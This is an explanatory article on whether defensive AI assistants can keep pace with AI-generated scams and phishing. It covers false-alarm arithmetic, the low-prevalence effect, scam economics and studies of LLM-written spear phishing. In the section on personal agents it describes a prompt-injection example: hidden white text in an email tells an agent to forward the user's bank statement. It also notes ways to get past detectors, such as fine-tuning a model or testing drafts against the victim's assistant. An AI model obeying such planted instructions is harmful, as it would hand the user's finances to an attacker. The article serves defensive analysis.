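# Can defensive AI assistants keep pace with AI-generated deception?

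## What a defensive AI assistant is and what keeping pace would mean

A defensive AI assistant is an AI system that examines the messages, calls, media or claims that reach a person, then warns the person, blocks the item or gives advice about it. It is meant to counter generative deception, which includes scams, impersonation, fake media and manipulative messages made wholly or partly with generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. It has made deception cheap to produce and keeps improving, and researchers disagree about whether defensive assistants can improve as fast.

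Suppose a woman receives a voice message in what sounds like her brother's voice. The speaker says he has had a car accident abroad, his phone is broken, and he needs £1,800 sent to a friend's account within the hour. A scammer cloned the voice from a short video her brother had posted online. The woman's assistant has access to her messages and transcribes the recording before she plays it.

The assistant can examine the content of the message, since synthetic speech may carry faint acoustic traces and the wording may resemble known scams. It can check the sender, here a number that is not in her contacts. If the message had contained a link, the assistant could check where it leads and how old the website is. It can also consider the request, which is for an urgent payment to an account she has never paid. It can check the claim that her brother is abroad, since his shared calendar may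 show that he is at work in Leeds. A better voice generator would improve the recording but leave most of the other evidence unchanged. A better language model might help the scammer more, by finding out when the brother really is abroad and timing the message to match.

The assistant's next step depends on how sure it can be. A mistaken warning does little harm, but blocking the message does a great deal if the brother really is in a hospital. The assistant can also verify the story, for instance by ringing the brother's usual number, which provides new evidence that further analysis of the recording would not. Finally, it can try to persuade the victim. This matters most in slow frauds, where a friendly stranger gains the victim's trust over weeks of recommending an investment. A "possible scam" label may do little there, so the assistant has to give reasons and answer the victim's objections.

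### The spread of personal agents

Phone makers and messaging services already build scam warnings into their products, and ChatGPT and Claude gained a scam detector for emails and texts in the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT and Claude just got a powerful new scam detector*. The assistant in the example goes further because it has standing access to a person's affairs. Such products, which their makers call personal agents, reached a mass market only in the autumn of 2026.

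Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse in the United States on 8 September. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Daily users rose from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November, by which time Meta had also launched Muse in the UK (The Media Leader, 2026, *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?*). OpenAI released rival agents, called Dots, in September to customers on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the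 user connects, and OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask".

But Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb each attribute only hundreds of transactions to AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026). Many people have evidently set up an agent without yet letting it do much for them. Neither the earlier numbers nor these transaction counts show how many people let an agent read their mail, which is the permission a defensive assistant needs most.

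Agents also change who the target is. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that an agent can receive a message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply itself. A deceptive message may then succeed without any human having read it. One way to attack such a system is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the AI system reads to make it follow the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. For example, an email might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. An agent that defends its user may therefore also give an attacker a way in. Money is at stake too, since the average purchase through Muse is over $200, according to Osmonbekov.

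An accurate assistant can still fail its user if it serves somebody else. *Loyal Agents*, a project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, treats this as a central risk because makers can tune agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. Its goal is for agents to meet something like the legal duties of care and loyalty. Meta, for example, intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so a warning that stops a doubtful purchase would cost Meta money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to have locally run AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025) quotes this proposal in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and doubts it.

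### Machine-made and deceptive are different things

Much of the research on this subject is about whether a machine produced an item, but the woman with the voice message needs to know whether somebody is trying to cheat her. These two questions often have different answers. A landlord with poor English may have a chatbot write an honest letter about the boiler, and a fraudster may type his scam by hand.

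Suppose a program could identify machine-written text perfectly, and honest people used AI for half of their mail. An assistant that treated machine-written mail as suspect would wrongly flag half of all honest mail and miss every hand-typed scam. It would flag even more honest mail as more people had agents write their email. Reviews already have this problem. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, cites an estimate that roughly one in five Google reviews may be AI-generated. Some of those reviews are fakes, and others presumably come from real customers who wanted help with their writing.

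Machine authorship is strong evidence of deception when a genuine item would have to come from a person. If the recording of the brother is synthetic, it is almost certainly a fraud, although people who have lost their speech sometimes use clones of their own voices. An undeclared AI-written essay breaks a school's rules whatever its contents. Machine authorship is only weak evidence of deception in a letter, an advertisement or a message from a company.

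### The terms, with an example of each

A detector is any program that sorts items into suspect and acceptable. Suppose an inbox holds 200 messages, 20 of them scams. The base rate, the share of all items that are deceptive, is 10%. A detector flags 24 messages, of which 15 are scams and 9 are honest. Its catch rate is the share of deceptive items it flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Its false alarm rate is the share of honest items it wrongly flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are deceptive, here 15 of 24, or about 63%. Users notice precision day to day, and it depends on the inbox as well as the detector. If scams became rarer, a larger share of the same detector's warnings would be wrong.

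A detector's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches everything. Most detectors give each item a score, and whoever runs them chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold raises both rates, so researchers report them together. For example, Thorat and Caines note that two detectors of machine-written text caught at least 99% of it at a 5% false alarm rate on RAID, a large public test set. They also note that several universities have declined to use a commercial detector of AI-written essays because it accused too many honest students.

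Part of that gap comes from drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as the items a detector checks come to differ from those it was trained on. A filter trained on fake parcel notices will do worse once scammers start posing as the tax office. Thorat and Caines produced a severe case in an experiment. They trained detectors on the same collection of texts in two ways. The standard way scores each text separately against its correct label, and the alternative trains the detector to rank machine-written texts above human ones. On student essays from their own collection, the standard detector did slightly better, so a school that tested only on those essays would have chosen it. On student essays from other sources, the standard detector at its best setting wrongly flagged 91.41% of the human-written essays, while the alternative wrongly flagged 0.66%. The two caught almost the same share of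 machine-written essays, 85.72% and 84.16% respectively.

New subjects and new AI models cause drift without anyone intending it. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, studies a defence and changes methods to get past it. For example, a scammer might open an account with the same assistant his victims use, send himself many drafts, and keep the one that raises no alarm.

Lastly, provenance is verifiable information about who or what made or sent an item. For example, a bank can sign its emails with a digital signature that only the holder of the bank's secret key could have produced, and the assistant can check the signature without analysing the text. The signature establishes where an email came from, but not whether the investment it recommends is any good.

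### Three measures of keeping pace

There are three things one could track to see whether the defence is keeping up: the share of deceptions that assistants catch, the harm that deception does to people, and the cost of the defence. Keeping pace, in the sense that matters to the people on the receiving end, is about harm. The defence keeps pace if the harm does not rise as generators improve. In the simplest case:

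harm = attempts × (1 − catch rate) × share of people who fall for what gets through × loss per victim

The catch rate is only one term of the product. If cheap generators increase the number of attempts tenfold and the last two terms stay the same, a catch rate of 90% has to rise to 99% just to keep the harm constant.

The measures can move in opposite directions. The following invented figures describe one town over three years. Each year, 5% of the messages that get through persuade somebody to pay, and each victim loses £1,000. In the third year, the town's banks also begin to hold payments to unfamiliar accounts for a day, and 97 of the 100 people who try to pay a scammer change their minds before the money is sent.

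| Year | Attempts | Share caught | Messages that get through | Victims | Total loss | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 5 | £5,000 | £2,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 25 | £25,000 | £1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 3 | £3,000 | £20,000 |

In the second year the detector is better and cheaper, but people lose five times as much. In the third year scammers write more convincing messages, the catch rate drops, the bill rises twentyfold, and losses fall below where they began. The defence kept pace in the third year but not in the second, though anyone who looked only at the detector would conclude the opposite. Even in the third year the gain was small, because the town spent an extra £19,000 to cut its losses by £22,000, not counting the inconvenience to people whose honest payments arrived a day late.

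Harm is also the hardest of the three to observe. Researchers can measure a catch rate in a laboratory within days, but losses come to light slowly, shame often keeps victims from reporting them, and the totals change for reasons unrelated to any assistant. Attackers may also shift from people who have an assistant to people who don't, which would make users safer but leave the population as a whole no better off.

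### Three positions

One view is that generation will eventually beat detection. In the version of this argument that Thorat and Caines describe for machine-written text, fine-tuning a language model (training it further on chosen examples) is an easy way to make its output evade a given detector. Whenever defenders release a new detector, attackers fine-tune again, and the cycle never ends. The underlying idea is that detectors rely on differences between fake and genuine material, and better generators leave fewer of them. The argument is weaker for deception than for text in general, because a scam has to ask for something that benefits the scammer, and better writing doesn't remove that request. If the pessimists are right, catch rates should fall over the years however much defenders spend, and losses should rise unless something other than detection holds them down.

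Thorat and Caines think that a defence can hold if people maintain it. They compare the problem to detecting automated accounts on social media, where both sides have kept adapting since 2010, and argue that nobody should expect a static detector to last. Their example is Pangram Labs, which collects the texts that confuse its detector and retrains on them. Its detector beat the other ready-made detectors by a considerable margin on their test. This is good evidence that a maintained detector outperforms a neglected one at a given moment, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against determined attackers over many years. Maintenance also requires fresh examples, computing power, money, and access to people's messages. A company with millions of users has an advantage because it can learn of a new scam from the first few victims and warn everyone else, but scammers who write a different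 message for every target take away much of that advantage.

Others think inspecting content is the wrong approach. They argue that the defender should establish who is on the other end, or make deception too expensive to be worthwhile, so that the quality of the fakes hardly matters. The woman's assistant doesn't need to judge the recording if it can ring her brother. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab project is drafting a way for agents to prove that a particular person authorised them, with permission that the person can withdraw. Meta is developing a standard with Shopify, Walmart and others for secure dealings between customers' agents and those of businesses, according to Osmonbekov. Holding payments for a day, as the banks in the invented town did, follows the same reasoning, since it makes each fraud slower and less likely to be profitable. Identity checks do little about a stranger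 who has no track record and may be honest. They also fail when a scammer has taken over the brother's real account, or when the person on the other end is who he claims to be but is lying.

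## Why rare deceptions produce mostly false alarms

A defensive assistant examines many honest messages for every deceptive one, so even a small error rate on the honest ones produces a lot of false alarms. If a woman receives 100 messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is deceptive, she gets 36 or 37 deceptive messages a year and roughly 36,460 honest ones. An assistant that catches 95% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag about 35 deceptive messages and 365 honest ones. She would get about 400 warnings a year, slightly more than one a day, and only about 9% of them would be right.

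Most people expect a much higher figure from a detector with such good error rates because they overlook how rare deceptive messages are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the sick people.

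### Bayes' rule

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. A share b of all messages is deceptive and the detector flags a share c of those, so b × c of all messages are both deceptive and flagged. In the same way, (1 − b) × f of all messages are honest and flagged. Precision is the deceptive part of everything flagged:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

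With the woman's figures this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of deceptive messages with the number of honest ones:

odds after a flag = odds before × (c / f)

The odds of deception before a flag are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by c / f, the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, gives the odds after a flag. Here c / f is 95, so those odds are 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10.5. A perfect catch rate would raise c / f only from 95 to 100, whereas halving the false alarm rate would double it. For a warning to be as likely right as wrong, c / f has to be 999, which requires a false alarm rate of about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of the example's 1%. For nine warnings in ten to be right, the rate has to be near 0.01%. Scammers face the same arithmetic, since most of the people they contact will never pay.

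A laboratory test needs many honest messages to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, tested five language models on phishing, or emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, caught 97.25% of the phishing in the larger of two test sets and raised no false alarms. That lack of false alarms is reassuring only if the model saw many honest emails. A detector with a false alarm rate of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms in n honest messages, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 / f. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 honest messages with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%. Those messages also have to include the unusual ones that people really get,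 such as a bank's genuine notice about fraud.

### A second check, and a filter upstream

The assistant can improve its precision by confirming each warning with a second check. The original check examines the message's content. Suppose the second examines the sender, catches 90% of scams, and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages. The assistant warns only if both checks flag the message. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the sender check is no more likely to flag an honest message that the content check has wrongly flagged than any other honest message. Then the sender check confirms 31 of the 35 true warnings but only 7 of the 365 false ones, and precision rises to 81%. However, the assistant misses about 5 scams a year instead of 2.

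Two real checks seldom make independent errors, because the same features of an honest message tend to mislead both. An honest new landlord who wants a deposit by tomorrow writes from an unknown number, presses for money and names an account that the woman has never paid. If the sender check wrongly flags half, rather than 2%, of the honest messages that the content check flagged, 182 false warnings remain and precision is only 15%. Two language models that read the same text would probably share many errors too, since they learned from similar material. Errors overlap less when one check uses evidence from outside the message. If the woman rings the letting agency, its answer doesn't depend on how suspicious the landlord's message looked.

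A filter that runs before the assistant instead lowers the assistant's precision. If the woman's mail and phone companies start removing 90% of scams before they reach her, only 3 or 4 deceptive messages a year arrive, while the honest ones still trigger 365 false warnings, so about 1% of the assistant's warnings are right. She is much safer than before, but her assistant looks nine times worse. It may in fact perform worse, because the scams that get past the companies' filters are probably the hardest to catch. If cheap generators instead increase the number of scams tenfold, nearly half of the warnings are right, but she is in more danger than before. Precision therefore can't measure whether the defence is keeping pace.

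| Situation | Scams that reach the assistant each year | True warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content check alone | 36.5 | 35 | 365 | 9% |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 36.5 | 35 | 36 | 49% |
| Content and sender checks, independent errors | 36.5 | 31 | 7 | 81% |
| Content and sender checks, overlapping errors | 36.5 | 31 | 182 | 15% |
| Companies remove 90% of scams first | 3.65 | 3.5 | 365 | 1% |
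| Ten times as many scams | 365 | 347 | 365 | 49% |

### When a warning is worth giving

Low precision doesn't make warnings useless, since a mistaken warning usually costs much less than a successful fraud. Let p be the probability that a message is deceptive, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, because it does harm only if the message is honest. Silence has an expected cost of p × m. The assistant should warn when silence costs more, and rearranging p × m > (1 − p) × a gives the rule:

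warn if p > a / (a + m)

Suppose a false alarm takes a minute of the woman's time, which she values at 50p, and the scam would take £1,800. The cost of a miss, m, is much less than £1,800, because most people ignore most scams without help and a warning doesn't save everybody who would have paid. If 5% of people would fall for the message and a warning saves half of them, m is £1,800 × 0.05 × 0.5, or £45, and the threshold is 1.1%. A warning that has a 9% chance of being right is therefore well worth giving. If m were £1,800, the threshold would be about 0.03%, which is below the base rate of 0.1%, and the assistant should then warn her about every message she gets, which is absurd.

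The threshold is much higher for stronger measures. If blocking an honest message does £300 of harm on average, and blocking a scam prevents the full £90 average loss, the assistant should block a message only when the probability that it is a scam is above 77%. The content check alone gives a probability far below that, but the two independent checks together just reach it. The harm done by false alarms also explains why schools worry so much about false accusations from detectors of AI-written essays.

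The assistant can also wait for more evidence before it warns the user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this for computer networks, where so few users are hackers that even a good system's alarm may point to an honest user. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the system pointless, so the paper works out policies for waiting until further signals arrive. Waiting would suit the slow investment fraud much better than an urgent request, because the assistant could record weak signs for weeks and warn the user when the stranger first mentions money.

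### Alarms that people stop heeding

The warning rule treats each message separately, but a false alarm today can make the user less likely to believe a true one next month. As an invented example, if the woman heeds 20% of warnings when most are wrong and 80% when most are right, the content check alone stops about 7 scams a year, while the two independent checks together stop 25, even though they catch fewer scams. A careful assistant would count this loss of trust as part of a, which raises the threshold.

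Axelsson centred his analysis of intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's activity records for signs of a break-in, on this problem. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 records a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 1 in 50,000. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a system with a more realistic catch rate of 70% has 58% real alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and 2% of its alarms are real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

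Axelsson then compared these requirements with published tests. Systems that flag any unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, and for some detectors only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real. A few systems that look for the known patterns of particular attacks came close to meeting his requirements, but he doubted that those results would carry over to working networks. In a large test for the US military, catch rates fell sharply when the attacks were unfamiliar, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. A scam detector tested on last year's honest mail would look better than it is for the same reason, since ordinary messages change too, for instance when people begin to let agents write them.

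A personal inbox is an easier case than his network, because scams are perhaps fifty times more common there than intrusions were among his records. His assumption that a security officer could tolerate half of all alarms being false carries over more directly, though he thought even that was generous. No experiments on security staff existed, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device at that rate. He also cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should test an alarm during working hours, when guards expect false alarms. A scammer could similarly send harmless messages that trigger warnings until the victim stops reading the warnings.

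Evidence from an ordinary workplace is more encouraging. Over 15 months, researchers sent mock phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of one company and found that warnings attached to emails worked well. This is good evidence that people don't routinely ignore warnings, but weaker evidence that they would still pay attention after a year of daily warnings that were wrong nine times in ten.

### People also miss what is rare

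The user is the last check on messages the assistant doesn't flag, and rarity makes scams harder to catch here too. In the example, the assistant misses about 2 scams a year among some 36,100 unflagged messages, or about 1 in 20,000. People miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

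Trained experts also miss more targets when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. With those additions, about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The radiologists also knew that the sitting was an experiment, but one would expect them to take more care over apparently real patients.

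An airport luggage-screening game comes closer to the rarity of scams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their success depended on how often each particular item appeared. By analogy, someone alert to fake parcel notices could easily miss a kind of scam she has never seen.

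Results from email experiments are less consistent. Sawyer and Hancock gave participants 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and found that attacks succeeded most often when they were rarest. But the security company Kaspersky points out that the sample was only 33 students. At 1%, each student saw three attacks, so if the groups were equal, the result for rare attacks came from 11 students and 33 attack emails. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people were worse at telling phishing from honest mail when phishing was rare. According to *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, they gave 54 people 100 emails each, 5, 25 or 50 of them phishing. But their participants did little better than guess at every rate, which left little room for rarity to make them worse.

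Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with real emails and more of them. She found no significant difference in how many attacks people missed at phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The email evidence therefore doesn't settle whether rarity itself makes people miss scams. Better experiments would be laborious, because each participant would have to read hundreds of honest emails to meet a handful of attacks. Nasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails*, therefore used equal numbers of each, which they list as a limitation. Participants who expect half the emails to be fraudulent probably do better than they would outside the study.

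How an assistant could help depends on why people miss rare things. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, and that people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. If scam victims are like this, a chance to cancel a payment would help more than a better warning. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of searches, and asked them at intervals whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained the extra misses in the 10% condition and rarity itself added little, though they still think rarity has some direct effect. In the woman's example, 9% of warnings are right, which is close to the 10% condition, so she may overlook true ones through inattention alone.

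Earlier experiments failed to remove the low-prevalence effect by slowing people down or by showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Having a second person check gave mixed results. Becker and colleagues had more success when they added extra searches with a known target among the real ones and told people afterwards where the target was. The 50 participants found more of the rare targets with the extra searches than without them, and raised no more false alarms. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled those in the extra searches, so practice on old scams might do little against new kinds.

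Companies already do something similar when they send staff mock phishing emails and train those who fall for them. In the experiment with 14,000 employees, that training didn't make people more resistant to phishing and may have made some more susceptible.

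## What deception costs the attacker and the defender

Most scammers want money, so the number of deceptive messages depends largely on whether sending them is profitable. A filter that misses some scams can still protect everybody if it catches enough to make scamming unprofitable, but scamming may remain profitable even when a filter catches nearly all of them.

### The attacker's profit condition

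Let c be the filter's catch rate, r the average return from a message that gets past it, and k the cost of sending one message. A share 1 − c of the messages gets through, so each message sent earns (1 − c) × r on average. Sending pays while

(1 − c) × r > k

To make the messages unprofitable, the filter therefore has to catch more than 1 − k / r of them, where k is the cost of sending a message and r is the average revenue from each one that gets through. Suppose a scammer tailors each message to its recipient, and 1 in 200 recipients pays him $1,000. Then r is $5. If each message costs $0.10, the filter has to catch over 98% of them. If AI cuts the cost to $0.01, it has to catch over 99.8%, which means missing fewer than 2 messages in 1,000 instead of fewer than 20. Defenders can often reach that rate only by accepting more false alarms.

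If a scammer instead tailors messages by hand, spends 20 minutes on each and values his time at $30 an hour, each message costs him $10, which is more than it returns even without filtering. He would save such effort for richer targets, such as a company's finance department.

Defenders can also reduce r. If a one-day hold on payments, like the one in the invented town, makes nine victims in ten change their minds, r falls to $0.50. Only the ratio of k to r matters, so the hold has the same effect as making every message ten times as expensive:

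| Cost per message | Catch rate needed if r is $5 | Catch rate needed if r is $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (tailored by hand) | no filter needed | no filter needed |
| $0.10 | 98% | 80% |
| $0.01 | 99.8% | 98% |

Cheaper messages also expose people whom scammers used to ignore. Suppose someone has so little money that each scam message she receives earns the scammer $0.50 on average, and her filter catches 90% of scams. Each message sent to her then earns 5 cents on average, so the scammer leaves her alone when a message costs 10 cents to send and writes to her when it costs 1 cent. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who deceive for reasons other than profit, such as a government willing to lose money spreading fake news abroad.

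### What a spam network earned

The best measurement of these quantities comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a criminal network of infected computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge. Storm's operators passed instructions to the infected machines through intermediate ones. The researchers ran eight of those intermediates and changed the links in some of the outgoing spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The copies took no payment details, so the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

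"Spamalytics" (2008) tracked, over 26 days, almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million at the time, and a pharmacy typically kept about half of each sale. A pharmacy that hired spammers at that price would have spent about twenty times what it earned.

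Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators were running the pharmacy campaign for themselves, so their main cost was the labour of writing the software. The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of the network, and they used that share to estimate that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. They warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and their revenue estimate is scaled up from only 28 sales.

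The big mail providers' filters already kept more than 99.99% of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts out of the inbox. Gmail let in 0.00683%, Yahoo 0.00173%, and Hotmail none. The business still survived because sending cost almost nothing and many smaller mail systems had little effective filtering.

A charge of one cent per email would have ended it, because those 350 million emails would have cost $3.5 million. The same charge would barely affect the scammer in the invented example. The scammer's cost per message would rise from 1 cent to 2, and the filter would still need to catch 99.6% of messages, down from 99.8%. The honest senders who write to the woman with 100 messages a day would together pay about $365 a year. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, impose a similar but small cost, since paid workers solve them for a fraction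 of a cent each.

Spammers were more vulnerable when they collected payment. In a later study, several of the same researchers tried to make 120 purchases from sites advertised in spam and traced the banks that received the payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods. A spammer could replace a blocked web address for under a dollar, but a new bank account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and found only one new bank. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to a list of these banks, which they said a few undercover purchases would keep current.

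One of the banks was in Latvia, and its Norwegian parent company confirmed that it had dropped the customer. Virus Bulletin thought the research valuable but doubted that closing these banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell anything. Someone who steals passwords doesn't need a merchant account but still has to turn the passwords into cash, which usually means recruiting people to move the money, and a better language model helps little with that.

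### Why some scammers announce themselves

Labour is the other large cost. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asks why scammers tell a story that most experienced internet users recognise at once, when they could easily lie about their country. On a website that collects scam emails offering a share of a fortune, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries.

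Herley's explanation is that the scammer has a false alarm problem of his own. The first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers it needs a long correspondence, and most of them see through the story before they pay. Let d be the share of respondents who will eventually pay, G the scammer's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who won't. Corresponding with everyone who replies is profitable only if

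d > C / (G + C)

If an attacker loses $20 on each respondent who doesn't pay and makes a net $2,000 on each one who does, the attacker breaks even only if at least 1 respondent in 101 pays. An absurd email raises that share because sceptics don't answer it.

By the same formula, if a language model conducts the correspondence and C falls to $0.20, the scammer breaks even when only about 1 respondent in 10,000 pays. Suppose he can choose between two emails. The plausible one attracts 10,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will pay. The absurd one attracts 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay.

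| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 20 | 10 |
| Profit if a person answers (C = $20) | −$159,600 | $18,200 |
| Profit if AI answers (C = $0.20) | $38,004 | $19,982 |

Once AI answers the replies, the scammer does better with the plausible email than with the clumsy one, and twice as many people lose money. If Herley is right, clumsy scams should become rarer as the labour of answering replies gets cheaper, and people who learned to recognise scams by their clumsiness would lose a useful sign.

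Cheap correspondence also makes it easier to start scamming. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. He has a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At $0.20 an attempt, the same money would cover 50,000 attempts and yield about 50 victims. Herley also argues that scammers who look for rare victims need an accurate way of choosing targets, but can learn one only from many past victims. A scammer who can afford 50,000 attempts is much closer to having enough victims to learn from.

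Herley suggests that defenders could flood scammers with replies from fake victims. If the scammer has a person answer them, 910 fake victims would wipe out the profit on the absurd email. If the scammer uses AI, it would take about 190,000 to wipe out the profit on the plausible one. Defenders could use AI to write the fake replies, but if they also paid $0.20 per conversation, they would spend about $38,000 to deny the scammer the same amount.

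The model is persuasive about incentives, but the evidence for it is thin. Herley shows that the wording of the emails fits what a profit-seeking scammer would choose. He has no scammers' accounts to check the model against, and scammers may copy emails that have worked for others.

### Experiments on AI-written spear phishing

Spear phishing is phishing that uses personal details to target a particular person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes an experiment, from before generative AI, in which drawing on recipients' social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. Such messages were rare because somebody had to collect the details and write the email, but a language model can now do both.

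In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and colleagues estimated that ordinary phishing was still the cheapest method under their assumptions, but that fully automated spear phishing cost only a little more for an attacker with a language model. They expected attackers to switch to it because it also works better.

In 2024 Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. Of those who got generic phishing, 12% clicked the link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, and so did emails that a language model researched and wrote by itself. When a person also corrected the model's work, the figure was 56%. The groups, of about 25 people each, were too small to rank the last three results, but the gap between them and generic phishing is too large to be chance. The researchers calculated that automation could make phishing up to fifty times as profitable for an attacker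 who targets a large audience.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports much lower rates from a trial inside a large educational organisation, using emails that seemed to come from within it. Of 684 people who received an AI-written email, 66% opened it, 12.7% clicked the link and 5.1% entered data on the page it led to. The two experiments used different people and pretexts, so they don't establish a typical click rate, but in both, AI-written emails did about as well overall as human-written ones. Click rates also overstate the attacker's success, since fewer than half of the people who clicked in the larger trial went on to enter data.

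In a 2026 study, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models write over 18,000 phishing emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough to tailor the emails. Raters found them less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. Most of the real emails weren't tailored to anyone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using a language model. The researchers also didn't send their emails to the account owners.

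*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of detail in phishing emails. The researchers asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write emails at four levels of detail, from only the workplace's name to a named coworker and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Across 1,436 ratings, each extra level of detail raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly double from the lowest level to the highest. If 20% of people would open the link at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. The study measured what people said they would do, and people who know an email is fake may judge it quite differently from people who find it in a busy inbox.

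Francia and colleagues found that workers grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a message came through a channel their colleagues wouldn't use. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that their emails named between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and other particulars, most of them invented, while the profiles behind the emails contained eight or nine. An assistant with access to its user's contacts and calendar could catch many of the invented ones. Both teams used models well behind the best of 2026, though, and a newer model with more information about the target would presumably invent less.

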